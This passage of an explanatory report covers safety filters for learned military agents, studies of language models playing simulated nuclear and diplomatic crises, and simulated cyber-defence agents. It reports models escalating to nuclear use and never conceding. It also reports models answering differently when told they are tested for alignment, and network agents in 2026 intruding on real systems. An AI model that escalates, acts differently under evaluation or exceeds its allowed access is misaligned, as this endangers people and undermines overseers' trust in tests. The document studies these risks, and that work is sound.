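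The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the pilot pushed against the upper limit and then the lower one. In another, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. The filter banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside the boundary, and for about 25 seconds it counteracted the pilot's attempts to roll towards the forbidden side. The hardest tests combined a geofence, altitude limits and a limit on g-force, and one lasted ten minutes.

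The combination of limits matters because obeying one can restrict the manoeuvre needed to obey another. In one of the combined tests, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees to turn it away from the geofence. A level turn at that angle takes 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. With a limit of 2 g, the aircraft could have banked to only 60 degrees in a level turn. At the same speed, its turning circle would have been more than twice as wide, so the filter would have had to act much further from the boundary.

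The aircraft did not cross any geofence or altitude limit, but it exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. The team had enforced that limit by capping the command, assuming the aircraft's response would never overshoot the command. The real controls were more complicated than the model, and the response did overshoot. The team suggests setting the cap a little lower or using a better model of the controls.

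The tests also showed the drawback of leaving the pilot some control near a limit. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the filter. A stronger filter response would reduce the bouncing but take more control away from the pilot. At the altitude floor, the filter already intervened earlier than the team thought necessary.

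The model behind the guarantee treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind and airspeed control. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. A slow aircraft cannot pull up as hard, so a large enough loss of speed could eventually undermine the altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues propose further limits to prevent this. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety software, so independent tests are desirable, though the Test Pilot School's involvement helps.

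A learned agent would test these limits differently from human pilots, who push against them steadily. A policy like those in the AlphaDogfight Trials can issue 50 commands a second and may reverse them rapidly. The theory allows for such commands, but the model of the controls might not. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" on the X-62 that are meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set. The same series of tests put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft. Kohler gives no figures on how well the rules worked.

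### Agents that come to depend on the filter

Engineers often also switch the filter on during training, particularly when the agent practises on real hardware that a mistake could destroy. The agent then learns with a filter that always catches its errors. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated whether agents can do without the filter after training. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes.

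Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. They compared four types of filter and several ways of including them in training, with ten random starting points for each combination. After training, they tested each policy 100 times, with and without its filter.

In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the target gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. An agent that trains behind this filter can fly straight at the target and leave the braking to the filter. Results for one common type of filter and one learning method show what happened when the filter was gone:

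| Task | Penalty in training when the filter stepped in | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The researchers found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter. Two agents with the same training set-up could differ because of the random numbers used to start their training, so an engineer cannot assume that a design that avoided dependence before will do so again. Penalising agents for triggering the filter made dependence less likely but did not prevent it. The most reliable method overall was to train without a filter and penalise the agent for breaking the limits. This is easy to do in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but often impossible on real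 aircraft.

An agent's dependence on its filter matters because it can remove nearly all the benefit of a second layer of protection. Suppose an agent breaks a limit in one flight out of 100 without a filter, and the filter fails in one flight out of 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both occur together in one flight out of 100,000. For an agent that breaks a limit in two flights out of three without its filter, like the worst group in the table, that figure would be about one in 1,500. Testers who only run the agents with the filter on would see no difference between them.

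Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) went further in training the agent and the filter as a unit. In *Learning When to Act*, they trained agents to decide both what command to send and how long to wait before sending the next. A drone that needs fewer commands needs less radio contact, which is valuable under jamming. The filter predicted the effect of each command and switched to a standard controller when the result would be unsafe, and the agent lost points each time.

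On three simple simulated systems, these agents could wait 1.45 to 3.51 times as long between commands as a classical method. Removing the filter shortened those waits by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 and made control less steady. In a more realistic simulation of a four-rotor drone, the finished agent never triggered the filter. The formal guarantee did not cover the drone, so this result is only empirical. A filter can therefore help an agent learn to wait longer between commands, even if the finished policy rarely triggers it.

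*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) trained a filter made of two networks, one to predict how much harm an action would eventually lead to and another to make the smallest correction that avoids it. The agent then learned its task with those corrections in place. Because the filter is learned, engineers don't have to write a model of the machine, which is hard to do for something like a humanoid robot with 29 joints.

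In a simulated walking task, the robot with the filter achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the score it earned without a filter. The filter can still select an action when every available action breaks the limit, whereas a conventional filter may be unable to. When somebody pushed the robot too hard for it to stay upright, it fell away from the person it was supposed to protect.

The drawback is that nobody can prove the limits will hold. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter is an approximation without a formal guarantee. Their agent also gets no reward for safety, which is left entirely to the filter, so the agent depends on the filter almost by design. This could be a sensible trade-off for a warehouse robot, but it is harder to justify when an opponent can search for cases that the filter gets wrong, as attackers did with KataGo. An engineer could reduce the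 risk by putting a simple, provable filter for altitude and boundaries behind the learned one.

### Whether an agent should keep learning after release

An agent that learns during a mission could adapt to an enemy's new jamming pattern within hours, whereas a frozen policy stays vulnerable until someone replaces it. This is a good reason to want continued learning in war, because opponents change their methods faster than an armed force can usually test software.

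Once an agent learns something, its policy is no longer the one testers examined. Hamilton and colleagues froze each network whenever they measured it, because otherwise the result would not describe any particular version. In a neural network, the same numbers contribute to many behaviours, so an adjustment that improves one can damage another, as happened when the simulated runner retrained against a single attacker. If each drone learned separately, a fleet would soon contain dozens of different policies, and after an accident investigators would have to recover the exact version that was flying. Poisoned data would also take effect before anyone could check it.

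It is safer to freeze the policy in flight, record what happens, retrain on the ground and release a new version after testing. The X-62 programme did roughly this, but very quickly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the team learned to load revised agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. That was a reasonable way to learn fast because two pilots on board could disconnect the agent. An uncrewed aircraft lacks that protection, and a fault in a new version may affect every aircraft that received it.

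Each new version needs testing again because evidence about the old one carries over only in part. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one flight in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 flights without a failure. A force that updates its agents every week could not fly that many tests between updates. It should rerun thousands of stored scenarios in a simulator overnight, but those runs cannot reveal errors in the simulator itself. A workable compromise is to put the new version through increasingly realistic tests, release it to a few aircraft first and keep the old version ready in case the force needs to return to it. Chris Ristich of the Air Force Research Laboratory, quoted by Kohler, describes such a series of tests, running from a digital test environment to the X-62 and then to uncrewed flights for final validation.

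A provable safety filter makes it easier to test a new policy. The filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy, so the proof about the altitude floor still holds, and testers can concentrate on whether the agent still does its job well. They still have to confirm that the new policy's commands do not expose a flaw in the model of the controls. If the aircraft itself changes, for instance by carrying heavier weapons, the filter needs new parameters and new tests even if the policy stays the same. If engineers trained the agent and a learned filter together, a change to either requires testers to retest both.

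### What a filter cannot enforce

A filter can enforce any limit that an engineer can write as a function of measured quantities, provided that a backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft within it. Examples include limits on altitude, distance from a boundary, g-force and separation from another aircraft. Some limits on weapons use can also be written this way. For example, a filter could block any launch outside a given area or after a given time.

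But no sensor measures whether a target is lawful. The same vehicle may be a lawful target while carrying ammunition but not while carrying wounded soldiers, and whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander expects to gain from it. An engineer could have the filter block a launch unless recognition software is at least 95% confident that the object is a military vehicle. The filter would enforce that condition perfectly, but it would be checking the software's confidence rather than what the object is. A good decoy raises that confidence even though no military vehicle is there. The officers on USS Vincennes and the Patriot crews likewise acted on wrong identifications.

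The method is also not well suited to launching weapons. A filter can blend two steering commands, but it can only allow or block a launch. Blocking is a natural backup when the alternative to firing is to wait. It is much less safe when the aircraft is defending a city against an incoming missile, because people may die if the shot is blocked. Decisions like these need separate checks on the agent's authority to act, made by a person or by a rule based on more than the aircraft's state.

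Automatic limits can also prevent only some provocations. A geofence can keep a drone out of another country's airspace, which removes one obvious way to start a crisis. The X-62 flew within 2,000 feet of another F-16 in a test that both crews expected. If a drone flew that close to a foreign patrol aircraft over disputed waters, the distance, speed and altitude could be the same as in the test, and so could the value of *h*(*x*), but the foreign crew might reasonably take it for an attack.

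## Escalation between automated forces and in simulated crises

A crew that mistakes a drone's close pass for an attack may lock its fire-control radar onto the drone. The drone's software may respond by jamming the radar, and the crew's escort drones may respond to the jamming. Each step could stay within the limits of a safety filter, but the conflict can still escalate, growing in intensity or scope, because each side's response prompts the next.

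### When responses feed on each other

Suppose that two automated forces each answer the other's last move, and that a single number measures how intense a move is. A radar lock might be 1 and a missile launch 10. Each side answers with 0.8 times the intensity of the last move, plus 1 to show resolve:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.8 *x*ₙ + 1

If each move is 0.8 times the previous one plus 1, a first move of 1 is followed by moves of 1.8, 2.44 and about 2.95. Both sides eventually settle at 5, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, and the confrontation continues at that level without growing. If the first move is 10, the moves fall to 5.

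If each side instead answers with 1.1 times the last move, the moves grow without limit. A first move of 1 becomes 1.1ⁿ after *n* exchanges and passes 10 at the 25th, which takes 25 seconds at one exchange a second. The operator in the river-crossing example needed 15 seconds to see, judge and stop an action, and by then the moves would have more than quadrupled in size.

When the two sides follow different rules, the outcome depends on the product of their multipliers. A force with a multiplier of 0.8 is stable against an opponent with 1.2, because the product is 0.96, but not against one with 1.3, because the product is 1.04. An armed force therefore cannot show that its rule is safe by testing it alone, because stability also depends on the opponent's software. Even a stable pair can be dangerous, because it can settle at a high level of escalation. If both sides also add 1 each time,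 the pair with multipliers of 0.8 and 1.2 settles at levels of 45 and 55. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson used similar equations in the 1930s to study arms races, which took years to unfold.

Sensor errors can also make a stable pair unstable, because each side responds to its own sensor readings. If both sides overestimate the other's moves by 40%, a multiplier of 0.8 becomes 1.12. Any overestimate above 25% is enough to make this pair unstable. Designers of air defences have good reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed attack, so both sides may well overestimate.

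Real conflicts do not move along a single scale. An opponent may back down, strike somewhere else or jump straight to a much larger attack. But the calculation is useful because it separates how fast the two sides exchange moves from how much the conflict escalates. If a person took five minutes to approve each move, 25 exchanges would take about two hours, but the level would still pass 10 unless somebody used the time to choose a smaller response.

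A cap on responses limits the growth. If one side never goes above 4, an opponent with a multiplier of 1.1 stops at 4.4. But an opponent who discovers the cap can attack at 6, knowing the reply will be weaker.

A learned policy has no written multiplier that engineers can inspect to see how strongly it will respond to an opponent. An agent trained by reinforcement learning in a wargame may respond too strongly because its simulated opponents tended to back down. Engineers can estimate the multiplier by running the agent against many kinds of opponent, but the estimate may be wrong for a kind they did not think of.

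### The flash crash and trading halts

Stock markets have already had a fast failure of this kind. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within the next 20 minutes.

The two US market regulators found that an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

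The exchange's software then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead other traders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. Prosecutors also said that he had contributed to the crash, but economists dispute how much his large orders mattered.

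A halt is much easier to arrange in a market than in a war. Every order for the contract passed through one exchange, which could halt all trading in it at once. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made that day at extreme prices. No third party controls the weapons of two hostile states, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Rivals would have to agree on a pause in advance and trust each other to observe it, because a force that pauses alone may be attacked while it waits.

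Halts can also backfire when people expect them. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets twice in four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended the rule. A commander who expects an automatic pause at a known level of violence has a similar reason to strike just before the pause.

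### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), the US research organisation RAND ran a wargame about a future crisis involving China, the United States and Japan, in which autonomous weapons were widespread. The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

To show resolve, players also gave their systems more autonomy. This may make a threat more believable, but it leaves people less time to stop an attack. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* reports the same concern and a warning that autonomous systems might too readily exploit a temporary advantage.

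RAND's result comes from one game, in which people had to imagine what future machines would do. It illustrates how unintended escalation could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

### Language models in charge of countries

Since 2024, researchers have been able to use AI systems as the players in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) simulated eight fictional countries, all run by the same language model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and could also send messages. A separate model described the consequences.

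The team tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten times in each of three scenarios, of which one was neutral, one began after an invasion, and one began after a cyberattack. In the prompt, the team told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

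All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the 14 days. They built up their armed forces even in the neutral scenario. GPT-4-Base chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

In the neutral scenario, only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. But a run contained nearly 600 actions, so GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run.

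The experiment's main score can make a model that makes many minor threats look worse than one that does little but sometimes launches a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues gave each action a weight, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and added up the weights. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored 9.78 without any violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat scored 4.44 despite using violence and occasionally nuclear weapons. Llama-2-Chat scored lower because it took far fewer actions.

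Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams through a crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first of two moves, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating the discussions of six-person teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

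GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to tell the crew to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The result is therefore mixed, although later papers often cite the experiment as showing that models are more aggressive than people.

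Two other findings raise concerns about using such models as stand-ins for advisers. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The models also reacted oddly to the president's instructions, which were to protect American lives first, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. Adding these instructions to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

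Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied which targets models choose to strike. In 90 simulated crises, Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. A measure of simulated civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A short test could end before most of this rise.

### Payne's nuclear crises

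In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of models play fictional nuclear powers against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention, called a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

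Payne also built accidents into the games. Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. This is not surprising, because if each action carries a 10% risk, ten such actions have a 65% chance of producing at least one accident.

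According to Payne, 95% of games reached tactical nuclear use, meaning battlefield strikes, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice from a lower step to the highest one. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

Nuclear strikes seldom made the other side back down, whichever count is used. In Payne's detailed count, the opponent de-escalated after four of the 28 nuclear moves at or above the tactical level that had a following turn, or 14%. The main text gives 18% for the same level. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives 25%, but in the full paper that figure also covers lesser nuclear moves. With only 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 33%, so these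 differences matter little.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely escalated as far as a tactical strike. In games with a deadline, it escalated at least that far every time and won six out of eight. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have concluded that it was restrained, perhaps too restrained.

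Escalation also depended on which models played each other, as the product of the multipliers would suggest. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning. In the same scenario, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic attack.

Signals of intent did little to help. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at the middle levels they went further than announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. Software that trusts an adversary because it was honest before could make the same mistake.

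### How much the headline figures show

Nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games is less damning than it sounds, because players had many chances to escalate that far. Six of the 30 options are at or above the level of a tactical strike. An average game had nearly 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. Players choosing at random would pick at least one of these six options in more than 99% of games of that length. Two of the six are threats against cities, so the count may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

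The unused concessions are much harder to explain by chance. Random players would have picked a concession about 175 times over the tournament, but the models never did.

The rules also favoured escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher action on the escalation ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, with some exceptions for nuclear threats. A side that took enough territory won outright. The models did not see the numerical values of the actions, but they could see who was gaining territory.

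Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that the regime would be destroyed if it lost. A model's use of nuclear weapons after such prompts reveals little. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

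In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

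League and Dawson ran each case just a few times. They note that their game, unlike Payne's, had no set goals and allowed freeform moves, and they do not know which difference mattered.

### Training text, objectives or menus

Rivera and colleagues suggested that the training text might be responsible for the escalation, because scholars of international relations have written more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie made a similar argument in War on the Rocks. League and Dawson suspect the objectives that designers give the players. The list of options may also be a cause, since including a nuclear strike may make it seem like a reasonable answer.

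| Suspected cause | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | No model in Payne's games made a concession, even when losing | The off-ramps in League and Dawson's first two cases; the change in GPT-5.2 between scenarios |
| Objectives and scoring | League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons only after Red received an objective; Payne's rules rewarded the higher move | The large differences between models playing the same game |
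| Menus of options | Rivera and colleagues and Payne used menus and saw nuclear use; League and Dawson let players describe their moves and at first saw none | Nuclear use in League and Dawson's third case; the eight unused concessions on Payne's menu |

The evidence is limited, but it best supports the model's objective as the cause of escalation. The third Red and Blue case is the only one in which researchers changed the objective and apparently little else. The causes can also combine. For example, a model may have learned from its training text that winning a nuclear crisis requires threats, but apply this only when told to win.

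An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same crisis and the same models in every game. In half the games, the players would have the objective of winning the dispute, and in the other half they would have no objective. Within each half, some players would choose moves from a menu and others would describe their moves freely. If objectives are the cause, nuclear use should be more common in games with an objective, in both formats. If menus are the cause, it should be more common among players who choose from a menu, whether or not they have an objective.

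To test whether training text contributes to escalation, researchers would need a model whose weights they can change. They could train one copy on accounts of crises that ended in compromise and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then run both through all four conditions. If the first copy escalated less in every condition, the training text would be at least part of the cause.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between nuclear use in 20% and in 50% of games, researchers need about 40 games per condition, or 160 for the four combinations of objective and format. That is a lot for human players but feasible for software. People who do not know the condition should classify the freeform moves, because a language model acting as judge could add its own bias. A group of human experts should also play under the same conditions. If they also use nuclear weapons when told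 to win, the game is more responsible for the escalation than the model is.

### Making the models more cautious

If instructions can produce escalation, they may also reduce it. Elbaum and Panter (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025) tested this in a version of the eight-country game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each setting ten times.

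Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut its average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33, or by 48%. Temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely words, and operators can change it after training. In a separate test at the original temperature, asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score to 2.76, or by 57%. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

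The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear actions to zero, but the baseline figure implies only about six across all ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion.

If a model's most likely answer in a particular crisis is to attack, a low temperature makes it more likely to attack, so lowering the temperature does not ensure caution.

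The game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it could not show what they lost through restraint. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and exploited this. A government might accept a slightly worse outcome to avoid a nuclear war, but it would want to know about that tradeoff before approving the prompt. It would also want to test the prompt under a deadline, because GPT-5.2 stopped holding back when it faced one.

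### The CSIS and Scale AI benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test in which models give advice in one step instead of playing a whole crisis. It has 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built the benchmark with the company Scale AI, which announced it on 3 December 2026.

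The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country being advised and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The team shuffled the options each time because models may favor an answer for its position in the list.

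The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, so a model that looks cautious on average can still recommend nuclear use more often than the others.

The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of escalation prompts. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would pass on only about 44% of prompts. But a commander who asked once could not tell whether the answer was the usual one.

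Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Sentences that raised the pressure for a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points. Scale AI acknowledges that the benchmark cannot show whether the gap between countries is a bias or reflects real differences in their military position.

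Scale AI also sells AI to armed forces. Drinkall lists two of its US defence projects: Defense Llama, a language model, and Thunderforge, a system of AI agents for military planning. The company therefore has an interest in governments using language models and in how governments test them. But it says that AI should not make nuclear decisions and that a good result would not show that a model is ready for use. The team has released the scenarios, prompts and answers so others can check the work.

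The benchmark gives much better statistics than 21 games do, but it has no opponent that responds to the model's choices. It can therefore show that a model recommends a threat too readily, but not whether two such models would settle down or provoke each other into escalating.

### Finding failures and certifying safety

If a model makes a disastrous choice in even one game, testers know it is capable of doing so. They cannot rule out such a choice by running any practical number of games, because they can easily miss a rare failure and the simulated crises may differ from the real one in ways that matter.

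Models may also behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the prompts also contained the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

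That sentence reduced the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and scores fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This changed mainly because success and public support counted for less. There was only weak evidence that civilian deaths counted for more.

Chupilkin does not take this as proof of deception. The sentence may instead have worked as an instruction to consider human values. Either explanation is a problem for testers, because the result of a safety test depends on a sentence that nobody would include in a real crisis.

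*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) states that no method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Two countries could therefore sign an arms control agreement and then rely on models whose behaviour neither could check. The Carnegie Council (2024) had called behavioural guarantees a bare minimum for military use and said that current methods could not provide them.

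There is still a good case for running the games. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nuclear strategy has always relied on a few historical crises, theory and small wargames. Simulations let researchers vary one assumption at a time over many runs, and refusing to use them would leave even less evidence. This argument is persuasive when the aim is to find weaknesses in a plan or a model, but much less so when the aim is to predict what human leaders would do, since Lamparth and colleagues found that models and experts differed on many individual actions.

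Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments. The five models that Rivera and colleagues tested and the three that Lamparth and colleagues tested are long out of date. By September 2026, Chupilkin was testing GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are newer than all three of Payne's models. Five of the eight models in the nuclear benchmark also had newer versions by then.

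The published experiments cannot show whether newer models are safer or more dangerous in a crisis, because the games changed along with the models. Rivera et al. and Payne have released their code, so a defence ministry could run the same games on a new model before buying it, using several deadlines and objectives and without telling the model that it is a test.

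## Agents on computer networks and the failed isolation of 2026

A language model that orders a nuclear strike in a wargame harms nobody, because the order is only text that the game's program reads. Agents that work on computer networks are harder to keep harmless, because the commands they use in a realistic test network also work on real ones. One wrong connection can turn an exercise into an intrusion. Such intrusions happened several times in 2026. For years before that, researchers had mostly trained network agents in simulators where they were impossible.

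### Learning to defend a simulated network

An intruder can move between machines in minutes, while the people watching a network have to pick out real attacks from alerts that are mostly false alarms. Many organisations already use fixed rules that isolate or reset a machine without human approval. Researchers hope to replace these rules with learned policies, and much of their work uses CybORG, an open-source network simulator.

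*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in CybORG supported by a defence research partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The first two challenges involved a small company network, and the third involved a network of drones. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, presents the fourth, in which five agents defend different parts of a larger network.

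That network has a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), simulated users go about their work and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. A defender can analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove an intruder's program, restore a machine from a clean copy or block traffic between zones.

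The agent sees only part of what is happening. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) explains that it typically receives a list of numbers, such as one digit per machine showing whether the monitoring has detected an intruder. In the paper's sample reward, the agent loses 2 points when an attacker holds a machine, loses 1 point for restoring a machine and gains 0.1 for leaving things alone.

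These numbers determine how readily the agent disrupts normal work. Suppose the 2-point penalty applies at every step and an intrusion would otherwise last five steps. Restoring the machine avoids a 10-point loss if an intruder is there, but incurs a 1.1-point penalty either way. The agent therefore scores better on average by restoring any machine with more than an 11% chance of holding an intruder. Most machines near that threshold are healthy, and on a real network one of them might be running an air-defence radar.

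### What the trained defenders achieved

*Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the winner of the first challenge, which had one policy for each of two known attackers and a third that chose between those two policies. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports average losses of 2.66 to 8.09 points per game against these attackers. The defender would lose 10 points for each step that an attacker held the most important server, so on average the attackers held it for less than one step per game.

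Learned agents did less well in the larger fourth challenge. The best of them finished fifth, behind agents that used handwritten rules, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025).

Even the ranking is uncertain. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran two leading learned defenders and found that chance alone gave one defender's 100-game average a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points that separated first and second place in the contest. Against a more damaging attacker, average losses rose from 187 to 1,116 points for one defender and from 136 to 843 for the other. Part of this increase came from the greater harm done by each intrusion rather than from weaker defense.

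Rice and colleagues built their test equipment to study what a human supervisor adds, and found that many of the supervisor's orders had no effect. Restoring a machine takes five steps in the simulator, and if a new order arrives while the agent is busy, the simulator discards it without an error message. A script playing the supervisor sent restore orders to two defending agents. 60.5% of its orders took effect with one agent and 35.8% with the other. When the script waited until the agent was free, about 99% took effect.

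With the delivery problem fixed, supervision recovered 67% of the extra loss from the more damaging attacker with one defender and 59% with the other. Before the fix, when orders were being lost, the figures were 49% and 14%, which misled the researchers by suggesting that the second defender was much harder to direct. A human supervisor would probably do worse than this script, which had exact information about which machines the attacker held.

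### How little carries over to real networks

Rice and colleagues know of no network in everyday use where a policy learned by reinforcement learning chooses the response to an attack. Almost all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks. Hicks and colleagues say success there may not carry over to real networks because the simulator may misrepresent the machines, users and attackers, and the short lists of observations and actions may leave out things that matter. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG lacks some of the actions available to human defenders.

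Researchers have had mixed results moving agents from simulators to emulated networks, which run real software on virtual machines. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, reported that agents performed as well on an emulated network as in the simulator based on it. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) mentions earlier work on a small network in which about a third of transfers failed. Moving agents between simulators can also be difficult. An attack policy that Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* won 99.1% of games in its own simulator and 47.4% in another.

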